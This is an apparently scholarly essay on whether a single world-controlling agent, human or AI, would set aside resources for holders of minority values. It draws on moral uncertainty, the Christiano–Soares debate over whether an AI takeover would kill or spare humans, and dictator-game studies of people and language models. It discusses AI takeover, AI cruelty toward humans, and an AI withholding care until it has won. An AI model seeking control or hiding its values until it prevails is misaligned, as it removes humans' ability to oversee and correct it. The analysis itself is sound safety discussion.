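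They also cite a large practical example, Open Philanthropy, which makes grants on behalf of the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It adopted an approach it calls worldview diversification, in which it divides its credence among several worldviews, each combining positions on moral and factual questions, and gives each some of the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues find the organisation's stated rationale somewhat imprecise, but the practice shows that people who control a great deal of money may choose to hedge between moral views when nobody forces them to. It is weaker evidence about a controller, because a foundation works alongside other donors and governments and can revise its grants every year.

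### Objections to proportional rules

The intuition in favour of splitting resources may be a bias. Lloyd mentions research on savers who spread their money evenly over whatever funds a provider offers. Many put four fifths of their money into bonds when four of the five funds are bond funds, but four fifths into stocks when four are stock funds. Lloyd answers that his own intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection better than any such intuition about investments. That answer is unlikely to persuade a controller that lacks the intuition.

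Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object more specifically that, if the views are linear, the bargaining rule is indifferent between splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. Most people who want to split their donations would dislike the coin toss, so perhaps they believe that each cause has diminishing returns. In that case, maximizing expected choiceworthiness could also recommend a split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the bargaining rule is worse than at least one version of the standard rule.

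A proportional split can also be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people seriously wrongs them. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or mosquito nets. If she splits her money evenly between the two programmes, the births and the prevented births cancel out. Both views hold that the nets do some good, although less than the preferred programme. If each view gives its preferred programme a score of 10, the other programme −10 and the nets 3, the even split scores 0 on both views and the nets score 3. The bargaining rule funds the nets. A controller that funded both a drive to fill galaxies with people and a campaign to keep them empty would waste resources in the same way.

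Choosing the disagreement point is a further difficulty, and a more serious one for outsiders. In an ordinary negotiation, that point depends on what the parties would do if talks broke down. A controller's moral views don't actually negotiate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that one has to choose a point that gives satisfactory results. If disagreement means that nobody gets anything, the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. If it means that the controller follows its favourite view, A already has everything, no deal can improve on that for A, and B and C get nothing. If A would keep half of the resources after a disagreement, the rule divides only the other half by credence, so A gets 85%, B 10% and C 5%.

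Lloyd thinks the disagreement point should give each view its fair share. This does produce proportional grants, but only because it assumes that a view held with 10% credence is entitled to 10% of the resources. It therefore doesn't explain why a controller would share at all, since the controller would first have to accept that assumption.

The bargaining rule also has the defect that its results depend on how a person groups her decisions, though this may matter less for a controller. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and who can also give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which treats the donation as the more important choice, and common-sense morality, which treats the killing as more important. If she considers the choices separately, the rule has her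 toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is close to the best combination on both views. Nobody can avoid the problem by planning an entire life as one decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be whatever plans a person is able to decide on at the time. A superintelligent controller could decide on far larger plans than Jenny, perhaps even one for all the resources it will ever have, so its choices would depend less on how it grouped them.

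### Whether doubt would survive reflection

All these rules take the credences as given, but a controller with superintelligent advisers could investigate ethics for a very long time. If there are moral truths and reasoning can discover them, a credence of 20% in a minority view would eventually rise towards certainty or fall towards zero. Science might also settle some doubts that look moral but also depend on facts, such as which physical systems can feel pleasure.

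In Lloyd's theory, shares follow a person's current credences. If she makes a deal between two views and later loses confidence in one, that view loses most of what the deal entitled it to. Lloyd doesn't want a person to live under "the dead hand of her past credences", which is reasonable for an individual. But under the same rule, outsiders whose grant depends on the controller's doubt could lose it when the doubt goes away, even if they accepted less earlier in return for more later.

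The controller might remain uncertain however long it reflects, because the evidence runs out or because equally reasonable ways of reflecting lead to different conclusions. It might also be unsure which rule to use for the uncertainty that remains. These doubts could justify a permanent grant, but nobody knows how large they would be or which views they would concern. It would be a coincidence if those views were the ones that powerless people actually hold.

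If there are no moral truths, the controller can still be unsure what it would endorse after ideal reflection. This uncertainty gives it a reason to fund other values only if it might come to hold them. Outsiders could reflect perfectly and arrive at values that are correct by their own standard, but a controller that knows it would never agree with them would give those values no credence. It would take their values into account only if it cared about the outsiders themselves, and doubt about its own values gives it no reason to care about them.

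### Finding out before giving anything away

Even a controller with lasting doubts could keep its resources and look for answers before committing them. In the earlier example, where the controller's credences are 70%, 20% and 10% and the stakes are equal, giving everything to A achieves an expected 70% of the possible value. Splitting in proportion achieves 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. Waiting for an inquiry that was certain to reveal the true view would achieve 100%, minus whatever was lost in the meantime. A controller that maximizes expected choiceworthiness should therefore wait as long as this loses less than 30% of its resources. Even an inquiry with only a 10% chance of success raises the expected total to 73%, which justifies losing about 4% of all resources.

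The bargaining rules can also favour inquiry. In Lloyd's model, each representative is certain that its own view is true. Each would therefore expect a reliable inquiry to confirm its view, so all of them could agree to set aside resources for one.

A world-controlling agency can delay using its resources more easily than anyone else, because it has no rivals to seize what it leaves unused. It could settle distant galaxies, store their energy and decide later what to do with them. Moral uncertainty gives it a strong reason not to spend everything on its favourite view straight away, but holding resources back is different from giving some of them to someone else.

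If the controller expects to resolve its moral uncertainty completely and then give everything to the winning view, holders of minority values might not mind, depending on their values. A rational agent can't expect its credence in a view to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it should already have changed its mind. So if the controller has 20% credence in a view B and expects a complete answer, it must think B has a 20% chance of winning everything. That chance is as good as a guaranteed 20% share for values that scale linearly with resources, but far worse for satiable values, which a tiny grant would satisfy.

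The controller gives B a 20% chance of winning, but if B is correct and the inquiry is good at finding the truth, B's real chance is much higher. People with correct linear values should then prefer an honest inquiry to a proportional split, while people whose linear values the inquiry would reject are better off with the split. But outsiders can't ensure that the inquiry is honest. A controller that dislikes where the inquiry is heading can stop it early or pick advisers who already agree with the controller.

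The case for an immediate grant is strongest where waiting would destroy what a view values. If there is a 10% chance that wild ecosystems have great value in themselves, turning the Earth into computers while the inquiry continues would destroy them before the controller had an answer. It could protect them for now with little loss to its other plans. People who need food and land during the inquiry have a similar claim if the controller thinks their lives might matter. The controller might withdraw these protections once it reached a conclusion.

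### When the correct view has almost no credence

A controller may have risen to power among people who shared its opinions, or its designers may have given it a fixed goal. It could then give the correct moral view a one-in-a-billion credence and never reconsider. If it divided resources in proportion to credence, that view would still get a billionth of them, which is plenty if the view is easily satiable but almost nothing if value on that view increases linearly with resources.

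A controller that maximizes expected choiceworthiness gives nothing to a linear view with so little credence unless the view's stakes are around a billion times higher than those of the favourite. Some correct views may have stakes that high, but a controller that accepted such ratios would also have to consider every other unlikely view with enormous stakes. It would give everything to the view with the largest product of credence and stakes, so it would choose a view that was a thousand times less probable than the correct one but had stakes a million times higher. Views invented to obtain the resources could easily rank above the correct one.

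The bargaining rules are safer for a correct view with modest stakes because an invented view doesn't get a larger share for having higher stakes. Invented views would still take up whatever credence the controller gave them, and there might be many of them. A view with zero credence gets nothing under any of these rules, and a controller that updates its credences by the ordinary laws of probability could never raise that credence above zero, however good the arguments for the view.

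## Benevolence toward the powerless

A controller that is certain of its own values might still give resources to people who reject them, because it cares about those people and wants them to have what they want. This care might not have to be strong, since a trillionth of the stars within reach is ten billion, more than one for every person alive.

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether a powerful agent would care even that much. They argued at length in the comments on Soares's LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argued that concern for the flourishing of all kinds of minds is part of human values, and that an AI wouldn't acquire it just by being intelligent. Christiano did not dispute this, but he read the post as also suggesting that an AI in control would care so little about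 people that it would kill them for their atoms, and he objected to that.

### Christiano's argument for slight care

Christiano starts from the claim that people care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thinks humanity would collectively devote much more than a millionth of its resources to satisfying the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. People kill cows because it helps them achieve something else, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

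His next premise is that natural selection hardly acts on a preference this small, so whether a mind cares about the weak in this way depends on accidents of its development. A mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to end up with one that favours the weak. Suppose a controller's values consist of 1,000 independent parts of equal weight, each with a 1% chance of being care for weaker agents. The chance that at least one part is such care is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. But if all the parts depend on the same accident, the chance is only 1%.

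Christiano noted that humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, show some benevolence toward weaker agents. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such agents, and he didn't see how general reasoning about minds could justify so much confidence. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and their developers select them for seeming kind.

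The last step in the argument is that a trillionth might be enough. Christiano describes the amount of care both as a share of resources and as the weight of a preference, which can differ. In the earlier model, if a linear controller gives a weight of one trillionth to people who would be halfway satisfied with a single solar system, it would grant them about 100,000 stars. That is far less than a trillionth of everything, but it would give them 99.999% of their maximum satisfaction.

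Sparing the Earth at the beginning could take far more care than this. One commenter estimated that leaving it habitable would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, and Christiano thought this was roughly right. If a controller discounted the future by 3% a year, a month's delay would lose it about 0.25% of everything it hoped to achieve, so it would have to give sparing the Earth about 1/400 as much weight as its other goals. It could give up less by storing people's brain states and running them later, but Soares thinks most people would count that as death. Christiano agreed that this possibility matters if the AI gives people a weight of only a trillionth, but thought that nobody would have to die at a billionth.

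Yudkowsky explains human kindness differently. In Christiano's summary in the thread, he attributes it to about ten accidents of human history. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, lived among relatives and allies, and used empathy to predict one another. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind and AIs practically none, because so many things had to happen in a particular way.

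Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten factors each add some kindness, a mind that lacks a few of them probably has others that also make it kind. This is a good reply if each factor can produce some kindness without the others. If kindness needed all ten at once, each factor on the list would make it less likely, and neither side showed which is the case. Christiano found one version of Yudkowsky's argument compelling. In that version, evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Training could therefore eventually remove the AI's kindness, but only if kindness lowers its score.

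### What counts as giving people what they want

Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. But he doubted that it would fulfill them in the right way.

An AI could fulfil the wishes people state, the wishes their behaviour reveals, or the wishes they would have if they knew more and had thought for longer. If it simply granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would end up alive and well. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they could. The AI would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up. Soares thinks human concern for others depends on one particular set of answers to such questions. An AI would probably arrive at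 different answers, and he expects most of them to be about as bad for people as extinction.

Soares also denies that people have the trait Christiano attributes to them. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish. But if the same $5 could instead satisfy the fish in a way that eventually led them to learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that, because it fits better with the rest of his values. Similarly, he expects that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it friendship instead of fulfilling the desires it already had.

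This is a serious problem for the idea that a small enough grant is always worth making. A controller with ample resources can easily leave people as they are and create improved versions of them elsewhere. But if it wants to improve these particular people, it can't also leave them as they are, however many galaxies it has. Soares considered whether humans might copy the alien civilisation, fulfil one copy's desires and teach the other friendship, but he doubted they would.

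Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help someone and she hates the help, they try something else. Some utilitarians might help people in ways that the recipients consider as bad as murder, but he thinks this is unusual. In practice, respecting someone's preferences involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and nobody needs a full theory of ideal reflection to avoid killing everyone. Another commenter suggested that a helper afraid of ruining an alien's life could leave the alien alone. Someone who cares about the alien's preferences can also care about how the alien would want to reflect on them.

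Leaving people alone would suit a minority that wants to keep its land and customs. It would do much less for a minority whose values require many galaxies, or one that objects to what the controller does elsewhere.

Soares answered that he worried less about help people would hate than about help they would accept one step at a time. People whose preferences are not very consistent might endorse every change and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Even so, the discussion moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with essentially random goals would keep people alive and change them to suit itself. He thought the argument supported a probability of at least one in 1,000 for this, but was unsure of his final estimate.

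Christiano still put the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. An AI that cared about people might kill them anyway in a war for control, through impatience, or because its other preferences about humans conflicted with their survival. He thought reasons to cooperate with other agents, including distant ones, mattered more than kindness.

By the end, Christiano and Soares disagreed mostly about how specific the relevant kind of care is. Christiano argues that a complete lack of concern is hard to predict with confidence, and Soares argues that some concern may not be worth much to its recipients, especially if it comes from an agent with very different values. Both make equally good cases.

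The care Christiano describes is also limited in what it offers minority values. It extends only to agents that already exist, so a correct moral view that nobody alive holds would get nothing from it. The controller may care about people's comfort but not about their causes. It could give a total utilitarian a long and happy life but refuse to fill even one galaxy with happy people for her, and she might consider that almost a total loss.

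### How people treat animals

Christiano's claim about a millionth is probably right about the amount. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is a little over $100 million, and animal shelters and welfare charities spend far more than that. But much of this money goes to pets that people love or species they admire. Conservationists may work hard to save an endangered species while doing very little to satisfy the wishes of its individual members.

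People also kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year. This fits Christiano's account, because he claims only that people don't harm animals for trivial gains. In the inequality from the start, people give the animals' preferences a positive weight *w*, but *C*, the loss of cheap meat, is greater than *wB*. Slight care therefore protects animals only when people would give up little by sparing them. A controller with advanced machines would probably have little use for human bodies or labour, so it would have less reason to farm humans than humans have to farm chickens. But it might still want the land humans live on, just as people have taken much of wild animals' habitat without wishing them harm.

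One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* hates factory farming and would spend a large part of their resources to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens and doesn't think adding chickens could improve a perfect world. A controller with this attitude might treat the holders of minority values well for the rest of their lives but do nothing to help those values outlast them.

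The treatment of animals has other weaknesses as evidence about controllers in general. The billions of people who care about animals share one evolutionary history, so they amount to little more than one observation about what minds are like. Animals also don't hold moral views that people think are mistaken. A controller that felt sorry for a suffering dissident might still feel no obligation to build the society the dissident wanted.

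### Dictator games

Economists have measured generosity towards powerless strangers with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, gets some money and decides how much to give another player, who has to accept the decision. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. In these results, 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the money, according to the summary in *Taking games* (Flage, 2024).

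These gifts may reflect the options on offer as much as any concern for the recipient. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave University of Maryland students $5 each and the dictators another $5. In the ordinary version, a dictator could give away up to $5 in steps of 50 cents. In a second version she could also take $1 from the recipient, and in a third she could take up to $5. In a fourth she could again take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity. The recipient's average final sum in the table is the original $5 plus or minus the average transfer.

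| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer | Recipient's average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| Can take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| Can take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| Can take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

If the students had simply wanted the recipients to have more money, the option of taking some should not have stopped them from giving. List suggests that this option changed what they thought others expected of them. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice when a dictator can only give, but it looks fairly decent when she can also take. Many dictators still took less than they could have, and 66% of those playing with earned money neither gave nor took.

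List's design followed one by Nicholas Bardsley, in which dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Bardsley, like List, found that dictators gave less when they could also take. Engel's analysis found no statistically significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) repeated the analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found a substantial one.

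A controller can take as well as give, so List's results seem more relevant to it than those of the ordinary dictator game. But the people under its control may already have something to lose. Flage combined 39 experiments, covering 7,262 decisions, in which the recipient starts with the money and the dictator chooses how much to take. Dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money on average, compared with 27.5% in ordinary dictator games. This gives some support to the readers who thought Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire was unfair.

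None of these experiments can detect care as slight as Christiano has in mind. The smallest gift in List's ordinary game was 50 cents out of $5, or 10%, so a dictator willing to give only a millionth counted as giving nothing. The 36% of Engel's dictators who gave nothing may include many people who would make a tiny sacrifice for a stranger. They may also include people who wouldn't, and a controller might be one of them, in which case everyone else's average generosity would be irrelevant.

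The games also leave some social pressure in place. List notes that behaviour comes closer to the selfish prediction when dictators are anonymous and the instructions are neutral. After consolidation, a controller would have no experimenter to impress, though it might still care about its self-image. More importantly, the recipient in these games is a stranger who can use money much as the dictator can. Flage found that participants take less from a charity than from an ordinary recipient, which suggests that people are more generous when they approve of the recipient's purposes. A controller that set aside resources for rival values would have to fund purposes it considered pointless or wrong.

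### Language models as dictators

If the controller were an AI, experiments on AI systems might seem more informative. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues had eight language models play the dictator game, with up to 100 observations of each model in each setting. They varied the wording of the request, the amount, the unit, and the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request). Most models typically offered an equal split. Versions of Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen was selfish more often than the others.

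Some of the models were very sensitive to details that should hardly matter. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used the abbreviation "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount increased, whereas people tend to become less generous.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave away an average of 46.4% by default, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers then identified features, or recurring patterns in the internal activity, that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. When they kept the generous prompt but set one group of features to their values under the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to an equally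 large random group of the remaining features reduced giving by only 0.6 points.

The researchers could also make the model more generous or more selfish by changing its internal activity, without changing the prompt. They tested this in a different game, in which an investor decides how much money to entrust to another player. The model invested 16.4% by default, 43.2% when pushed towards generosity, and 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness. Mood may have a similar influence. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models dividing between $5 and $15 gave more after prompts designed to evoke sadness, but the results for models without extended reasoning were less consistent.

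This is reasonable evidence that developers can produce AI systems that behave generously by default, but much weaker evidence that such systems would be generous with resources they wanted. A language model has no obvious use for the $10 in the game, so it may give up nothing by sharing it. Einwiller and colleagues mention a lack of self-interest or goals as a possible explanation, along with a habit of giving the fair answer because it is safe. The models in their study and in that of Zhang and colleagues were also small or old by late-2026 standards. A better test would give a model a goal to pursue over a long task and measure how much of its progress it would give up for someone whose goal it had reason to reject.

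Models' sensitivity to prompts also matters, because an AI controller's benevolence could depend on whoever trained or instructed it. If changing one word in a prompt can halve what a model gives away, a selfish ruler could probably build a selfish AI without much trouble.

### Malevolent rulers

The people who play dictator games are mostly ordinary volunteers, whereas a human controller would have won a struggle for power. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that people with harmful personality traits, particularly narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends), may be unusually likely to win such struggles. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are among their examples of rulers who seem to have had such traits and who caused enormous suffering.

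Even a rare trait can become a serious risk if it helps people gain power. Suppose 1% of people would enjoy frustrating those who disagree with them, and each is 20 times as likely to become the controller as someone without this trait. The chance that the controller has the trait is then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.99), or about 17%. These figures are invented, and historians can't test the personalities of dead dictators, so the true chance could be much higher or lower. Ruthlessness may also help only some kinds of people take power. A world republic or an AI project with many overseers would select its leaders differently from a military coup.

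Each trait would also affect a grant differently. A purely Machiavellian ruler might fund minorities while he needed their support and stop once he had consolidated power, because he gave their values no weight. A narcissist might want a large population to admire him, which would keep people alive but leave them little freedom to pursue other values. A sadist would give other people's preferences negative weight, which could be worse for them than being ignored.

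An AI could be cruel even without a cruel ruler. A commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI that gives a trillionth of its concern to weak agents couldn't give another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer. The argument about messy minds applies equally to kindness and spite. If each of the 1,000 independent parts also had a 1% chance of being spite, the chance of at least some spite would be the same 99.996%. Since neither preference needs many resources, a controller with both might keep some people in comfort and torment others, much as people maintain both wildlife reserves and factory farms.

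Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with their preferences, and said he was arguing only against the prediction that it would be indifferent to them. The commenter thought it might be better to be killed than to find out what such an AI wanted. There are some reasons to expect more kindness than cruelty from systems trained to be helpful and harmless.

### Whether slight care survives reflection

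If many AIs compete for resources before one takes control, those that care slightly about people and spend a little on them may lose to those that spend nothing. A patient AI could avoid this disadvantage by spending nothing on people until it had won, provided its values didn't change before then.

After winning, the controller might think for a very long time about what its care for others involves. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the thread that human ideas of kindness would probably not hold up under that much thought. He thinks it more likely than not that after reflection he would give existing beings no special consideration over others who could exist instead. He compared this to someone from an earlier age who is shocked that modern people do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people do nothing for them because they no longer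 believe they exist, not out of cruelty. In the same way, a superintelligence might conclude that "existing agents" and "preferences" were confused ideas and stop caring about them.

Christiano doubted that people who had enough time to think would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing agents. Even if they did, and their kindness fell from a millionth to a hundred-millionth, it would still be 10,000 times more than a trillionth. But this calculation assumes that reflection affects only how much people care. Habryka worried that reflection would change whom they care about, in which case a controller could become more generous and still give nothing to anyone now alive.

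Another commenter replied that an AI with anything like kindness would notice if its reflection was heading towards a horrifying result and steer away from it. Habryka answered that the result wouldn't seem horrifying to the AI. He gave the example of people who come to accept hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. The process of reflection that leads them there horrifies him but doesn't bother them at all.

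The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought most humans and aliens would, on reflection, still want to preserve existing beings who didn't want to die. He could imagine deciding that the resources supporting his own existence had better uses, but he wouldn't make that decision for people who objected. He also expected many agents to make trades or binding commitments before they had finished reflecting. He thought this was probably unwise, but it would let their current kindness influence their actions long after they stopped feeling it.

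## Pluralism and the terms of a grant

A benevolent controller gives people resources because it cares how their lives go, so it may override their wishes when it thinks something else would be better for them. A pluralist controller holds that people are entitled to live by their own values, even where it thinks those values are mistaken. Such a controller could think a sect's way of life is pointless, expect it to make the members unhappy, and still leave them land to practise it on.

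A mild pluralism only increases the weight *w* that the controller gives to other values, while a stricter kind takes some resources out of the calculation. Someone deciding how to do the most good with her money doesn't count her neighbour's savings as money she could use, and a strict pluralist would treat other people's share of the world the same way. The size of the grant would then depend on what the controller believes it owes to others.

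### A framework for many communities

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick called his version of this idea a framework for utopia. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could design the ideal society, even if a single ideal existed. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes the alternative as a community of communities, in which a common framework protects everyone's rights and their freedom to join different voluntary associations. The framework is libertarian, but a community inside it could be a monastery or a commune.

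Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) summarizes Nozick's three kinds of utopian. Imperialists would force everyone into one pattern of community, missionaries hope to convert others peacefully, and existential utopians want only their own kind of community to exist and be viable. Nozick's framework suits everyone except the imperialists.

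However, a missionary controller would be much more dangerous than a missionary neighbour. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any unaided person into almost anything. A controller with one could convert every minority without force. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, but under a single controller the adviser would probably come from the controller too.

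The political theorist Chandran Kukathas prefers a "liberal archipelago" of separate communities with no single authority over them. He thinks even Nozick's minimal state is the wrong institution to protect such a framework. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he argues that the state's taxes might choke off communities that produce little surplus, and that a state guaranteeing the right to leave would have to decide what that right involves. A controller that already owns everything would not need taxes, but it would still have to define the right to leave. It would also have authority over every community, so an archipelago could exist only while the controller chose not to interfere.

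### Paperclips in the back garden

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends liberal toleration to agents with very strange values. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would kill everyone to make more. Carlsmith imagines instead a sect of kind, law-abiding people who like to spend their own money on paperclips. A liberal society would treat this much as it treats stamp collecting.

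He calls a preference about what other people do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". Most theories of what makes the world good produce such preferences, because they rank the whole world, including people's private choices. A total utilitarian, for example, can always think of a better use for someone else's possessions, but liberal norms limit what she may do about it.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man is close to the position of a controller. He wakes up inside a peaceful civilisation that spends all its resources on paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness, and he is strong enough to take it over. Carlsmith thinks the man should probably leave its inhabitants mostly alone, and perhaps escape to another planet, even though the man cares far more about happiness than about paperclips.

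This attitude gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own, but it doesn't treat all preferences equally. Carlsmith rejects the view that we should simply satisfy as many preferences as possible, partly because that view would have to count the preferences of sadists.

### Shares for everyone and layers of the cosmos

Bostrom and colleagues ask what governments should aim for if superintelligent AI is coming, and try to give advice that people with many different moral views could accept. Under their principle of universal benefit, everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence gets a share, even a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, because everyone bears the risk. A second principle, epsilon-magnanimity, favours satisfying a wide range of values when this takes only a minute fraction of all resources. A third, continuity, favours limiting how far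 wealth and power become concentrated or change hands.

They calculate that 5% of world output could pay all 7.6 billion people a basic income of $40,000 a year if the economy grew to about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, or about six doublings. They think that for an extremely rich state, the difference between giving 0.1% and 10% might matter much less than the difference between giving 0.1% and nothing.

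Bostrom and colleagues also argue for spreading power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives, so it makes sense for them to agree on individual rights while nobody knows who will end up in charge. The argument is weaker after consolidation, when the controller knows it has won.

*Stratified Utopia*, a forum post from 2025, describes a more detailed division of space. It assigns the Earth and its surroundings to mundane values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, and the distant galaxies to exotic values, such as maximizing total wellbeing. Its ten levels start with a world like ours but without factory farming or extreme poverty, move outwards through much longer lives and virtual worlds, and end with matter arranged for purposes that people today might not understand.

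In a numerical example from the post, each side values its favourite kind of resource 100 times as much as the other kind. If each side starts with half of everything, both score 50.5. Dividing the cosmos by layers raises both scores to 100.

With the same numbers but no bargaining, a controller with exotic values that owned everything would score 101, and the mundane side would score nothing. If the controller gave up the nearby resources, its score would fall to 100 and the mundane side's would rise to 100. A controller maximizing a weighted sum would do this only if it gave the mundane side a weight above 1/101, or about 1%. A strict pluralist would do it at any weight if it thought people were entitled to their home.

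The author puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5%, the product of four guesses: a 75% chance that resources go to the values that want them most, a 50% chance that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, a 45% chance that they still want different things when the division takes place, and a 30% chance that the division lasts. One commenter complained that the whole argument worked backwards from an appealing picture, and the author agreed that this was a fair criticism.

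Dividing territory also does little for people who want the same place. Some would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. The distant galaxies would be contested too. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* expected them to be divided among many rival long-term values, and every linear value system would lose in proportion to what the others received.

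### Who counts as a claimant

Every scheme of this kind needs a list of recipients. Equal shares for eight billion people would come to about 2.5 galaxies each, but as with benevolence, a correct view that nobody held would get nothing. A lone philosopher with correct values would have far more than she needed if those values were satiable. If they were linear in resources, she would get an eight-billionth of what she hoped for.

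If the controller gave equal shares to value systems instead, a church could collect ten shares by splitting into ten denominations. Giving each system a share in proportion to the controller's credence in it would avoid this, but a pluralist thinks people have a claim even when their views are wrong.

Under universal benefit, a claim depends on having been alive, or exposed to harm, at the transition. This rule is clear for humans, since children born later could inherit from their parents. It is harder to apply to AIs, because a group that knew the cut-off date could create millions of AIs with its own values the day before. An earlier date would prevent this, but would also exclude AIs created after that date for other reasons.

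Carlsmith thinks a fair scheme should probably include some AIs. Yudkowsky proposed having an extremely advanced AI carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what existing humans would want if they were idealized, to the extent that they would want the same things. He argued, partly on grounds of fairness, that the programmers should consult all of humanity and not only themselves. Carlsmith argues that the same reasons favour including AIs that already share the world with us and whose interests matter morally. If the programmers exclude these AIs because the AIs' values differ from human ones, they could exclude many humans on the same ground, and eventually everyone but themselves.

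This is a good argument against drawing the line at the human species, but it doesn't establish where to draw it. Carlsmith is inclined to extend toleration even to some sophisticated agents that may not be conscious, since he doubts that present ideas of consciousness will survive scrutiny. His tentative criteria are how sophisticated an agent's mind is and whether it would have made a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. These criteria could exclude most animals, and he leaves open whether wild animals have rights to their territory.

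### Groups that multiply

Once the controller has drawn up a list, people have a reason to add names to it. Digital minds could do this quickly by copying themselves. Suppose a million people belong to three groups, and the smallest group makes copies until there are 128 of each member, which takes seven doublings.

| Group | Original members | Members after copying | Share if everyone alive counts equally | Share if each group's total is fixed |
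|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 900,000 | 39.6% | 90% |
| B | 90,000 | 90,000 | 4.0% | 9% |
| C | 10,000 | 1,280,000 | 56.4% | 1% |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem for elections. A democracy facing it must deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for the most copies. One way to deny an equal vote is to split a parent's voting rights with each new child or copy, so that the total for each "clan" stays constant. The last column of the table applies this rule to territory.

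The fixed total removes the incentive to multiply, but each member of group C now has only 1/128 of an original member's share. The copies didn't choose to exist in such numbers. To prevent the poverty that could result, Bostrom and colleagues mention requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough to guarantee it a good life.

The controller also has to decide what happens to a person's share when her values change. If a member of group B adopts group A's values and takes her share with her, groups can gain resources by converting people, and they will invest heavily in doing so. If her share stays with group B, she loses her livelihood by converting, which would trap people in communities they no longer believe in.

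### Forbidden uses and the people inside

Even very permissive pluralists forbid something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick held in his later work that any society may coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights (rights against interference). Carlsmith would allow outsiders to stop torture in a private living room, and thinks the same should apply to the torture of digital minds on a home computer. He notes that liberals usually justify crossing a boundary by pointing to a worse violation inside it, such as child abuse or genocide, rather than to a dull use of resources.

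Digital minds make even this minimal rule difficult to apply. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong in themselves, for instance because they contain suffering minds. Enormous numbers of such minds might run inside a processor, with no voice or face to show distress. Treatment that would hurt a human might be harmless to a mind with a different constitution. To enforce a ban, the controller would have to inspect every computer in every granted domain and interpret what it found. These inspections would also make it easy for the controller to interfere for other reasons.

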